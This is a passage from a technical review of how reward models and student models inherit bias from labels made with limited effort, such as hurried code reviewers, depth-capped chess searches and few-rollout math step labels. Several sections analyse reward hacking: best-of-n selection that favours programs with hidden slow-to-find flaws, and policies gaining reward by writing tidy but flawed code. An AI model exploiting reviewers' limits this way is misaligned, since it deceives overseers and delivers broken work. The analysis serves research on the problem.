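| 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The best line through Teacher A's labels is 4, 5, 6, which matches the true values. The teacher's mean squared error is 2, the misfit is also 2, and the student's error is 0. Teacher B's labels already lie on a line, so the student copies them exactly. The misfit is 0, so the theorem guarantees no improvement, and the student does no better than the teacher. Teacher B overrates longer outputs, roughly as one would expect from a reader who has a fixed time limit and approves anything without a visible flaw. A student flexible enough to fit any three points would copy Teacher A's labels too.

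*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student classifier can correct its teacher's mistakes. Wrongly labelled examples must have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and the student must usually give neighbours the same answer. A student that repeats the teacher's mistake on one example then also has to get many neighbouring examples wrong, which lowers its agreement with the teacher's labels.

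A test of this theory used film reviews and a teacher that called a review positive if it used "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, correcting none of the teacher's errors. A student built on a pretrained representation of sentences did better on negative reviews, where the teacher's error was 11% and the student's was 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher's error was 33% and the student's worst was 35%. The measured link between wrongly and correctly labelled examples was also weaker for positive reviews, as the theory predicts.

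Their theorem also requires the teacher to be wrong on fewer than half the examples in each true class. The five-minute reviewers pass this test for flawed programs as a whole, if slow and quick flaws are equally common, because they miss about 43% of them. But they miss 78% of the slow flaws. If programs with slow flaws mostly resemble one another, their neighbours carry the same wrong label and the student has little to correct them with. Correction is more likely if they resemble programs whose flaws are quick to find. (The theorem treats the teacher as a fixed rule, so it fits a group of human reviewers only loosely.)

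In other theorems, most of the student's gain comes from reducing *variance*, the part of the teacher's error due to chance in its training. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression and finds that a student can filter out noise left over from the teacher's training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the convexity condition and concludes that a gain is more likely when the student approximates the teacher's posterior mean, roughly an average over the teachers that training might have produced. Such averaging would not remove a mistake that all those teachers share.

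*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) states the limit most clearly. In the simplified networks it studies, a student that stops training early can reduce the teacher's variance but cannot recover what the teacher could not represent. If the truth has a component beyond the teacher's capacity, the student's error falls by a constant factor at most. An effort limit seems closer to missing capacity than to random variation in training, since every label has the same limit, but this is an analogy, and the theorem does not cover time limits.

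Two papers report more encouraging results. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) shows that the student's bias can fall below the teacher's when the student can represent the truth exactly and needs fewer dimensions than the teacher to learn the task. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a student that learned a task's hard features in pretraining and needs the teacher only for the easy ones. A single training step on the teacher's labels adds the easy features and keeps the hard ones, but too much training can make the student forget the hard ones. A reward model that could already recognise flaws that are slow to find might benefit similarly if training stopped early enough.

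How much a student improves on its teacher also depends on the mix of examples. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies data with a majority and a minority group, such as birds photographed against typical and untypical backgrounds. With enough labels, the student always outperforms the teacher if the minority's share is the same in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labels. If the shares differ, say 40% and 10%, the student can do worse than the teacher even with unlimited labels. In tests on four image datasets, students of teachers trained on unbalanced data improved less on their teachers when their own data was more balanced. Adding more of an underrepresented kind of output, with labels from the same biased source, can therefore backfire.

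### Lost order and the best of *n*

Capping labels can destroy information that no model trained only on those labels can recover. If a program records every time-out as 10, positions with true costs of 12 and 40 both get the label 10, and a perfectly fitted model predicts 10 for both. In practice, small accidents of training determine which position scores better, and adding more labels brings the two predictions closer to equal.

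Selecting outputs by score makes the problem worse because it favours overrated outputs. In *best-of-n* sampling, a policy produces $n$ outputs and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this effect to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

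Suppose a policy writes clumsy but sound programs 60% of the time, programs with a two-minute flaw 30% of the time, and tidy programs with a twenty-minute flaw 10% of the time. Hurried reviewers misread clumsy code and reject 30% of the sound programs, so sound programs get an average label of 0.70. Programs with a two-minute flaw still average 0.08, and those with a twenty-minute flaw still average 0.78. A perfectly fitted reward model therefore scores programs with a twenty-minute flaw highest. The top-scoring program in a batch of $n$ is sound only if the batch contains at least one sound program and none with a twenty-minute flaw, which has probability $0.9^n - 0.3^n$.

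| Outputs sampled | Average score of the pick | Pick is sound | Pick is sound, with full-effort labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.66 | 72% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 65% | 97% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 43% | over 99% |
| 16 | 0.77 | 19% | over 99% |

As the number of samples grows, the picked program's score keeps rising but its quality falls sharply. Only one program in ten has a slow flaw, but with sixteen samples, more than four in five of the picked programs have one. The outcome is also very sensitive to the reviewers' error rate. If reviewers misread 20% of the sound programs instead of 30%, sound programs would average 0.80, just above the programs with slow flaws, and the reward model would pick a sound program whenever the samples included one.

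Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. Quality can therefore improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. The table shows improvement followed by decline. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded measure of true quality, which seems too broad. If the top-scoring 0.1% of outputs in this example were also sound, the share of sound picks would be 72% at two samples, 5% at fifty and 99% at five thousand, so it would change direction twice. With best-of-n, quality does change direction only once when true quality rises and then falls with the score, as it does in the table.

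### Cheap labels or careful ones

Anyone paying for labels has to choose between many cheap ones and fewer careful ones. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) works out the best choice for policies that train on simulated runs scored by a learned reward model. It assumes the policies are trained with REINFORCE, a standard method that uses a sample of runs to estimate the *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the policy. If the errors in the rewards are independent and average zero, they increase the variance of the estimate, but it is still right on average.

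Say each run costs $c$ to annotate and the reward noise at that price has variance $\sigma^2(c)$. A fixed budget $B$ buys $B/c$ runs, so the bound on the added variance is proportional to

$$\Phi(c) = c\,\sigma^2(c),$$

and the best price is the one that makes this product smallest. Averaging several independent annotators, for example, divides the variance by the same number that multiplies the cost, so $\Phi$ doesn't change and neither option is better. If some of the noise remains at any price, the cheapest labels win.

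Timor and colleagues use the term bounded fidelity for the case where noise falls linearly with the time spent on each label and reaches zero at some maximum time. If labels become free of noise at twenty minutes, $\Phi$ is proportional to $c(1 - c/20)$, where $c$ is the number of minutes per label. This is 0.95 at one minute, 5 at ten minutes and 0 at twenty. Ten-minute labels therefore add the most variance, while very cheap and very careful labels add almost none. This comparison includes only the variance from noisy rewards. Careful labels also cost more, so the budget covers fewer runs, which increases the ordinary variance between runs. Counting that variance too would favour very cheap labels.

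All of this depends on the noise having a mean of zero at every price, and an effort limit breaks that assumption. For a program with a twenty-minute flaw, the average label is 0.78 after five minutes, 0.37 after twenty and 0.08 after fifty, so the price changes the mean as well as the noise. Timor and colleagues treat bias separately. With $K$ runs, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is

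$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl[\tilde g^{(1)}\bigr] + \bigl\lVert \nabla_\theta B_H(\theta) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from one run and $B_H(\theta)$ is the total bias that a policy with parameters $\theta$ collects on average over a run. More runs shrink only the first term. The second is zero if the policy can't change how much bias it collects, as when every step of a fixed-length run gets the same bonus. If the policy can collect more bias by writing tidy code with hidden flaws, the term remains however many runs the budget buys, and the case for the cheapest labels falls apart. Timor and colleagues test other parts of their paper by experiment, but the annotation-budget results are derivations only.

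### Following a shift from raters to policy

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, trace a bias through the whole pipeline. They worry that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction $f$ of the comparisons come from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of preferring one answer by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, raters who would have split evenly on a pair of answers instead split 53 to 47.

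Correlation between raters does not change this shift, but it makes it harder to measure. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits the 53% exactly gives the favoured answer an extra 0.12 points. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk then consider an ideal policy that maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from the original model. An extra $\Delta r$ in the reward gap multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by

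$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}.$$

The odds rise by about 13% with $\lambda = 1$ and more than triple with $\lambda = 0.1$, so a three-point shift in the labels can cause a large shift in behaviour if the penalty is weak.

They note that the same mechanism applies to systematic shifts in preferences from any source, so it also covers haste. In the earlier pair of programs, slow reviewers preferred the flawed one 5% of the time and quick reviewers 73%. If a fifth of the comparisons are quick, the flawed program wins 18% of the time overall, and the fitted gap moves from −3 to about −1.5. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, and would until about two-thirds of the comparisons were quick. But with $\lambda = 1$, a fifth is enough to make the policy's odds of writing the flawed program about 4.5 times what they would be with slow reviews alone.

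Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive these steps under stated assumptions and measure none of the quantities in them. Their values for $f$, $\delta$ and the correlation are illustrative. The evidence they cite for strain among raters comes mainly from content moderation, and they say direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. Their planned pilot study on three versions of an open model would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether stressed raters caused any differences.

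They also point out a weakness in the usual check on reward models, which measures agreement with human preferences on comparisons held back from training. If those comparisons come from the same raters under the same conditions, they contain the same bias. A model that gives programs with slow flaws a score of 0.78 would look perfectly accurate by that check, because other five-minute reviewers also approve 78% of them.

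## Experiments with deliberately limited teachers: search, games and small models

In puzzles and games, an exact or much better answer is often available, so researchers can deliberately limit a teacher and check the results. They have done this with chess programs, puzzle solvers, card-playing bots and small language models. Most of these studies measured how well the student played or solved problems, which is only indirect evidence about bias in the labels.

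### A solved chess endgame

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, measured the bias of search labels directly, without training a student. They used the endgame of king and rook against king, which is small enough for a database to hold the right answer for every position. Each of the database's 28,056 entries either gives the number of moves White needs to checkmate Black if both sides play perfectly (at most 16) or records a draw.

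To imitate an imperfect evaluation, they added a random error with a mean of zero to each value. The standard deviation of the errors ranged from 0.25 to 20 moves across experiments. A program then searched a fixed number of turns ahead, looked up the corrupted values where it stopped, and worked backwards by minimax, with White choosing the fastest mate and Black the slowest. The depths were all even numbers up to 32, so White always made the last choice before the lookup.

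Although the errors in the table averaged zero, the search results were too low on average at every noise level, so checkmate looked closer than it was. Most of this bias appeared in the first two turns of search, and noisier tables produced more of it. Sadikov and colleagues trace the bias to White's last choice, which takes the minimum of several noisy values. Black then picks the highest of several values that are already too low, which does little to correct them. Black's choice may also have less effect here because a lone king has fewer moves than a king and rook.

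They also measured the error that remains after correcting every result for this average shift. For tables with a noise level below 3 moves, searching deeper hardly reduced the total error and sometimes increased it. But the remaining error fell sharply, and White played better with deeper search, up to a point. With noisier tables, White couldn't force mate within the 50 moves the rules allow.

The bias therefore behaved much like a constant added to every position's value, so a reward model that learned these labels could still pick good moves. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* cautions that nobody knows how general this finding is. The errors were also independent from one position to the next, which is unlikely for a real evaluation.

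Sadikov and colleagues report the bias as an average over all positions and don't break it down by distance from the search limit. Their program also couldn't recognise checkmate, so it used a corrupted value even when the game ended within its search. A normal search would label those positions exactly, and whether errors gather near the limit depends on that difference.

The same endgame could be used to test whether capping a search biases a reward model trained on its labels. A researcher could label positions with a four-turn search, train a network on the labels, and measure its errors against the database at each distance from mate. The search and game studies that trained a student come close to this, but none of them trained a reward model on depth-limited labels and checked its errors against exact values.

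### Heuristics learned from short searches

Hadar and colleagues' *limited-horizon Bellman learning* comes closest on the training side, since its networks learn costs from searches that stop early. The usual method, one-step learning, looks only one move ahead. Its label adds the known cost of that move to an estimate of the remaining cost from the network still being trained.

The limited-horizon method replaces the single move with a short search:

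1. Sample a state of the puzzle, for example by scrambling it from the solution.
2. Run a search such as A* from there for $N$ expansions, where one expansion generates all the states one move away from a given state. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the heuristic.
3. Link every state on the frontier to an imaginary endpoint, at a distance equal to the state's heuristic estimate.
4. Find the shortest distance from each state in the search to the endpoint, by running Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, backwards from the endpoint. These distances are the labels.

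One search can therefore label many states. Running the shortest-path method from the endpoint also handles loops in the search, which would cause problems for a simpler program that passed values back one state at a time.

In the graph by Hadar and colleagues, the start has a one-step label of 6, but its correct value is 3. Every move counts as 1, and the lowest estimate among the start's neighbours is 5, so the label is 6. The limited search reaches the goal in three moves and needs no estimate there, so its label is correct. One-step learning would also reach 3 eventually if the program stored a separate value for each state and kept updating them all. A neural network doesn't store separate values, so adjusting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others, and one-step learning is no longer guaranteed to reach the correct value.

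Under a limit of $N$ expansions, some states get more lookahead than others. The starting state benefits from the entire search, while a state that the program expands last usually gets little more than a one-step label. Errors in the network's estimates should therefore affect states near the frontier most.

Hadar and colleagues compared seven ways of training the same network on three puzzles: Rubik's Cube, the 35-tile sliding puzzle, and Lights Out on a 7 × 7 grid, where pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off. One method was ordinary one-step learning on randomly sampled states. Three took their training states from searches of 10, 50 or 100 expansions but kept the one-step labels, and the other three used the same searches for the labels too. They trained the network three times with each method and tested it on 200 problems per puzzle, allowing ten minutes per problem.

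Ordinary one-step learning did worst. On Lights Out it solved between 4.7% and 13.2% of the problems, depending on how many states the solver expanded at once. On Rubik's Cube it solved 68.8% when the solver expanded one state at a time, and it generated about a hundred times as many states as the networks trained with one-step labels on states from searches. Those networks' labels also looked only one step ahead, so on this puzzle most of the improvement came from the choice of training states.

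Longer lookahead in the labels had mixed effects. On the sliding puzzle, networks trained on limited-horizon labels solved more problems throughout training than networks trained on one-step labels for the same kind of states. They also did better on Lights Out, except at 10 expansions. On Rubik's Cube, networks trained on one-step labels did better in every comparison at the end of training. On the sliding puzzle, limited-horizon labels from 10 expansions worked slightly better than those from 100, so more expansions did not always help.

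Hadar and colleagues suggest that very long horizons can introduce approximation errors or fit the network too closely to particular deep paths. Another possible reason is the downward bias from taking a minimum over more estimates. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they measured problems solved and states generated, not how the networks' estimates compared with true costs at different distances from the limit.

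Lights Out would make this comparison easy. The order of the presses doesn't matter and pressing the same light twice has no effect, so a solution is just a set of lights to press. On a 7 × 7 grid each pattern has exactly one solution, and a computer can find it almost instantly by solving a system of linear equations. The number of lights in the solution is the exact cost-to-go, so a researcher could check every label and prediction against it.

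### Chess evaluations made in 50 milliseconds

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish, the teacher, had 50 milliseconds per move, and the student networks chose moves without any search. The table compares the students with the teacher and with Stockfish under a different limit. It uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%, and 10,000 puzzles with solutions from the chess site Lichess.

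| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network with 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The two versions of Stockfish used about the same time, because a position has roughly 30 legal moves on average and 30 × 50 milliseconds is 1.5 seconds. Yet the second was 224 points stronger, with an expected score of about 78% against the first. This is presumably because the teacher spends as long on terrible moves as on good ones, while a single search can spend more of its time on promising moves. The strength of a capped teacher therefore depends on how it divides its time as well as on how much time it has.

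The best student was 412 points weaker than its teacher, but this gap doesn't show how much harm the 50-millisecond limit did, since the student would probably have fallen short of a perfect teacher too. The puzzles can't show it either, because the teacher missed only about 20 of the 10,000, which left few mistakes to copy, while the largest network missed about 460. Ruoss and colleagues also measured agreement with the engine on new games, but the same engine labeled those games under the same limit.

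Ruoss and colleagues did find one flaw that passed from the labels to the student. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of an ordinary score, and they labeled every such case as a 100% chance of winning. A mate in three and a mate in five therefore got the same label. In won positions, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them, and it occasionally drew or even lost. The labeling rule caused this, and a longer search under the same rule would have given more winning moves the same 100% label. To fix the problem, they had Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this.

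Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, give a better idea of how much the limit matters. They trained a network of the same size on Ruoss and colleagues' data, but only to predict the teacher's best move. To choose an engine for grading the network, they tested a newer version of Stockfish under several limits. They measured its performance on 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, and its agreement with the original labels on ordinary test positions.

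| Stockfish limit | Correct first move in puzzles | Agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 98.8% | 61% |
| 0.5 seconds | 99.2% | 62% |
| 1.5 seconds | 99.4% | 63% |
| Depth 10 | 97.2% | 52% |
| Depth 20 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Depth 30 | 99.4% | 64% |

Giving the teacher thirty times as much time corrected its answers on only 6 puzzles in 1,000, while the student network chose the wrong first move on about 320, roughly fifty times as many. This is reassuring about short limits, but each puzzle has a single move that is much better than the rest, and engines find such moves quickly. A short limit might do more harm in positions where a mistake takes a long time to show. The low agreement with the original labels isn't evidence of that, because ordinary positions often have several good moves.

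The comparison varied only the engine that graded the student, whose training labels all came from the original 50-millisecond searches. Mészáros and colleagues couldn't reproduce those labels, partly because the amount of searching an engine can do in 50 milliseconds depends on the computer. A labelling team that buys faster machines therefore changes its effort limit even if its time limit stays the same. The researchers chose a fixed depth of 20 for grading, since openings and endgames may need different amounts of time for moves of similar quality.

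### Deeper teachers in a card game

If labels made with limited effort hold a student back, a teacher that searches deeper should produce a better student. Klačan and Zhang (2026) tested this in *From Imitation to Interaction* using Schnapsen, a two-player card game with hidden cards. Their teacher was a bot that deals the unseen cards at random, plays on at random to a fixed depth, and picks the move with the best average result. It used four samples per move and a depth of 2, 4 or 6.

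At each depth they recorded 20,000 games between two copies of the bot and trained a small network to predict from a position and a move whether the player would win. The network then played by choosing the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without looking ahead. Each network played 10,000 games against each version of the bot, so the standard error of a win rate is about half a percentage point.

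The three students were about equally strong, and all of them lost to all three versions of the bot, with win rates between 29% and 42%. The student of the depth-2 bot won 50.2% of its games against the student of the depth-4 bot and 50.0% against the student of the depth-6 bot. Against any one bot, the three students' win rates were within 2.3 points of each other. The largest difference was against the depth-2 bot, where the depth-2 bot's student did best and the depth-6 bot's student did worst, the opposite of the order expected if deeper teachers produced stronger students. The bots themselves differed much more, since the student of the depth-4 bot beat the depth-2 bot in 40.3% of games but the depth-6 bot in only 29.0%.

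This suggests that something other than the teacher's depth limited the students. They had one hidden layer, learned from a fixed set of games, and couldn't search during play. Klačan and Zhang tentatively attribute the limit to the imitation method itself. Their second kind of agent used a network of the same design but learned from 1.2 million games it played against the bots. The best of these agents won 57% of its games against a depth-8 bot. But it also looked ahead during play and had far more games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

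The labels in this experiment also differed from search scores, because each one recorded who won the game and was always correct about that. The teacher's limit affected the labels only through the moves it played afterwards, so a good move could get a label of 0 because a shallow bot then played badly. Klačan and Zhang measured only win rates, so their results don't show whether the predicted chances of winning were too high or too low, or for which positions.

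They also trained agents against bots that used 4, 20, 40, 60 or 80 samples per move. The agent that faced the 20-sample bot was the strongest, and those that faced bots using more samples did worse. They apparently trained only one agent per setting, so this ordering could be partly luck.

### Proofs with an exact or a cheaper heuristic

A teacher with more information can even make a student less accurate. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) taught language models to write logical proofs by showing them how a search program finds such proofs. Each problem consists of facts and rules in English and a statement to prove. A program checks the whole proof and gives it a score of zero if any step is wrong.

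The search program works outwards from the given facts. It ranks each new fact by the number of steps needed to derive it plus an estimate of the steps still needed to reach the goal, and it explores the fact with the lowest total first. Opedal and colleagues compared three estimates. The best was the exact number of remaining steps. The second, the dependency heuristic, takes less computation. It treats a rule with several conditions as if any one of them were enough, so it can underestimate the remaining steps but never overestimates them. The third was zero for every fact, which turns A* into Dijkstra's algorithm. All three versions find a shortest proof, but those with worse estimates usually explore more dead ends. These teachers are limited by the quality of their heuristic and have no cap on time or depth.

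The students were two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Before training they solved almost none of the problems. On a dataset of fairly small problems, the 3-billion model reached up to 93.5% accuracy after training, compared with 79.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which was given only worked examples in its prompt. In the first stage of training, the students learned to imitate written-out searches. Training on searches from either version of A* with a real heuristic gave similar accuracy on this dataset, and both gave higher accuracy than training on searches from Dijkstra's algorithm.

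On a second dataset, with longer proofs and a much larger search space, the ranking changed. Students of the exact teacher had poor accuracy, although their correct proofs were efficient. Students of Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses no information about the goal, were the most accurate. Opedal and colleagues conclude that the exact heuristic is hard to learn when the search space is large, and they expect that training on more than the 2,000 examples they used would help. A perfect search contains few wrong turns, so a student sees few examples of how to recover from one. The efficiency figures count only correct proofs, so they may overstate the efficiency of a student that solves mainly the easy problems.

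In the second stage, the students practised by reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards depended on the heuristic. Let $x$ be the sum of the search program's rankings for all the facts a student used, and $x^*$ the same sum for the search program's own solution. A correct proof then earns

$$r = 2^{\,1 - x/x^*},$$

and an incorrect one earns zero. A student that matches the search program gets 1, and one with twice the total gets a half.

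A heuristic that gives rankings that are too low weakens the penalty for detours. Suppose the shortest proof uses four facts, each with a ranking of 4, so $x^* = 16$. A student who also explores a useless fact whose ranking should be 6 has a total of 22 and gets a reward of 0.77. If the heuristic gives that fact a ranking of 2, the search program tries it too, and $x^*$ becomes 18. The student who takes the detour now gets 1, and a student who doesn't gets 1.08. The direct proof still earns more, but its advantage has shrunk from 30% to 8%.

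Rewards based on either heuristic led to efficient proofs on the first dataset, where the low-compute heuristic is nearly as good as the exact one. On the second, where the low-compute heuristic is barely better than none, both rewards gave a compromise between accuracy and efficiency. Opedal and colleagues calculated every reward by running the search program on the student's proof. They did not train a reward model, but they suggest that future work could train one on searches like these. Researchers could then compare the model with the exact heuristic to test whether it repeats the low-compute heuristic's errors.

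### Small models as teachers

For language models, researchers have mostly limited the teacher by size. The best-known experiment is by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones and compared the results with the same larger models trained on correct labels. They summarised the outcome as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

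$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 62%, and the same student with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. In reward modelling, where the models predicted which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. The larger students also overfitted to the weak labels. Their accuracy on the human preferences rose and then fell, sometimes within the first pass through the training data, while they kept getting better at matching the teacher. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it requires some of the better labels that the method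 is supposed to do without.

In this task the human preferences served as the correct labels, even though they came from people with limited time. The experiment therefore measures recovery from a small model's mistakes, not from the mistakes of hurried people. Burns and colleagues also warned that strong models may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because they have learned from so much human writing. If so, the results could be too optimistic for labels from hurried people.

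Students can surpass their teachers more easily when the teachers make different mistakes. Mészáros and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which a network trained on chess games played better than any individual player in its data. This is partly because different players make different blunders, which average out, and because the network can combine the players' strengths.

The similarity between teacher and student seems to matter in the same way. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. Students gained more from weak teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, which would make this kind of correction harder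 over time.

This result may be less discouraging than it looks for developers who use the same model to write quick labels and to initialise the reward model, even though the two share nearly all their weaknesses. A small teacher makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge or ability, while a hurried one may have the knowledge but no time to use it. A reward model built from the same network might therefore recognise some flaws that the quick verdict missed. These experiments did not test this, which would require training the reward model on a model's quick verdicts and testing it against the same model's slow ones.

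## Experiments with step labels estimated from a few rollouts

Process reward models for mathematics provide the closest thing to a full test of whether a reward model repeats the errors in capped labels. Their training labels often come from about eight rollouts per step. People have also marked similar solutions by hand, so researchers can check both the labels and the trained models against human judgement.

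### From rollouts to a label

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, set out to label the steps of solutions without paying people to read them. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer. If $K$ rollouts from a step end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the known answer is $a^*$, the soft label (the share that succeed) and the hard label (1 if any succeeds) are

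$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\,\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*].$$

If each rollout succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $K$ fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The hard label therefore calls the step correct with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
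|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains a mistake, but the completer recovers from it 10% of the time. The step then gets a hard label of "correct" 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 81% of the time with sixteen. If a step is sound but so hard to continue from that the completer also succeeds only 10% of the time, it gets a hard label of "incorrect" 43% of the time with eight rollouts. Adding rollouts therefore makes the labels more accurate for sound steps but less accurate for wrong ones.

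A hard label is equally likely to be positive or negative when $p$ is about 8% with eight rollouts, or about 1% with 64. Errors on sound steps occur mostly below that point, and errors on wrong steps mostly above it. Some errors lie far from it, because with eight rollouts a mistake from which the completer recovers half the time is labeled correct 99.6% of the time.

The soft label is an unbiased estimate of the completer's success rate, $p$, because its average is $p$ for any number of rollouts. But it is a biased estimate of the step's correctness, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. If $p$ is 10%, the label is on average 0.9 too low for a correct step and 0.1 too high for a wrong one.

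Training pulls a reward model towards the average label, so a model that fits either kind of label perfectly would rank steps by $p$. It would score a mistake with a 30% chance of recovery above a sound step with a 10% chance of success, whatever the value of $K$.

The chance of a labeling error also grows with the number of steps. Suppose a correct solution has ten steps and the completer succeeds 30% of the time from each one. All eight rollouts from a given step then have a 6% chance of failing, so about 45% of such solutions have at least one correct step labeled as wrong. This probably overstates the problem, since completers usually succeed more often from later steps.

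### How often the labels disagree with people

Wang and colleagues hand-labeled 160 steps from solutions to problems in GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. With a large completer and four rollouts, hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. As they added rollouts, the hard labels agreed less often, which they attribute to false positives, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. With only 160 steps, the 86% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so a small decline could be due to chance, but the formula does predict a decline.

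Agreement is much lower on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K, a large collection of marked steps from solutions to competition problems. The labels agreed with people on only 61% to 66.5% of steps. Larger completers didn't help. General-purpose models with 14 and 32 billion parameters had lower F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

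Ding, Shi and colleagues, in *SCAN*, used the benchmark *ProcessBench* (2024) to find out which way such labels err. It contains 3,400 machine-written solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step or recorded that there is none. The problems come from GSM8K, the competition dataset MATH, and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Four completers made eight rollouts per step, and the first step with no successful rollouts counted as the detected error. The researchers also had each completer attempt every question 16 times from scratch to measure its success rate.

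Most labels that placed an error too early were on questions the completer rarely solved, because it couldn't finish even after a sound step. Other labels placed the error too late because a completer can repair a mistake and still reach the right answer. For the more capable Qwen completers, these late labels were concentrated on questions they usually solved, while for the Llama completers they were spread more evenly. On questions that a completer usually solved, its labels were more often late than early, and small delays were more common than large ones.

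The formula gives this pattern if recovery gets harder as a solution builds on its mistake. Suppose the completer recovers 10% of the time right after the error, 5% after the next step and 1% after the step after that. Eight rollouts then detect the error at the right step 43% of the time, one step late 38% of the time, and two steps late 18% of the time.

Overall, the labels were wrong in 51.8% of solutions with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen completer and 56.2% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, marking an error at the wrong step, missing one or marking one where there was none. The same cap of eight rollouts makes labels too harsh or too lenient depending on how the completer's ability compares with the question's difficulty.

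### Adjusting for the completer's ability

Ding and colleagues correct for this by dividing a step's success rate $c$ by the completer's success rate on the whole question, $s$:

$$\hat{c} = \min(c/s,\ 1).$$

If the completer solves a question half the time from scratch and also half the time after a certain step, that step has done no harm, and dividing by $s$ raises its label from 0.5 to 1. The label of a wrong step with a success rate of 0.25 also rises, to 0.5. The division amplifies noise when $s$ is small. On a question that the completer solves 10% of the time, one lucky rollout in eight gives 0.125/0.1 = 1.25, which the cap on $\hat{c}$ lowers to the full score of 1.

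They therefore use only questions that the completer solves fairly often. They apply the corrected soft labels to the detected error and the two steps before it, where the real error most likely is if it was detected late. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. If a solution's final answer is right, all its steps are labeled correct without being checked.

*ProcessBench* scores a reward model by the share of faulty solutions in which it finds the first error, $e$, and the share of correct solutions it accepts, $a$. Its F1 is their harmonic mean,

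$$F_1 = \frac{2ea}{e+a},$$

so a model that accepts everything scores zero. *SCAN* reports an improvement in average F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, just above the 56.5 of a model trained on PRM800K. But the 19.9 belongs to the original language model when prompted to criticise solutions, not to a reward model trained on uncorrected rollout labels. A fairer comparison comes from a further experiment in which both versions also learned from a stronger critic. With about 100,000 examples each, the uncorrected labels gave 52.5 and the corrected ones 60.8.

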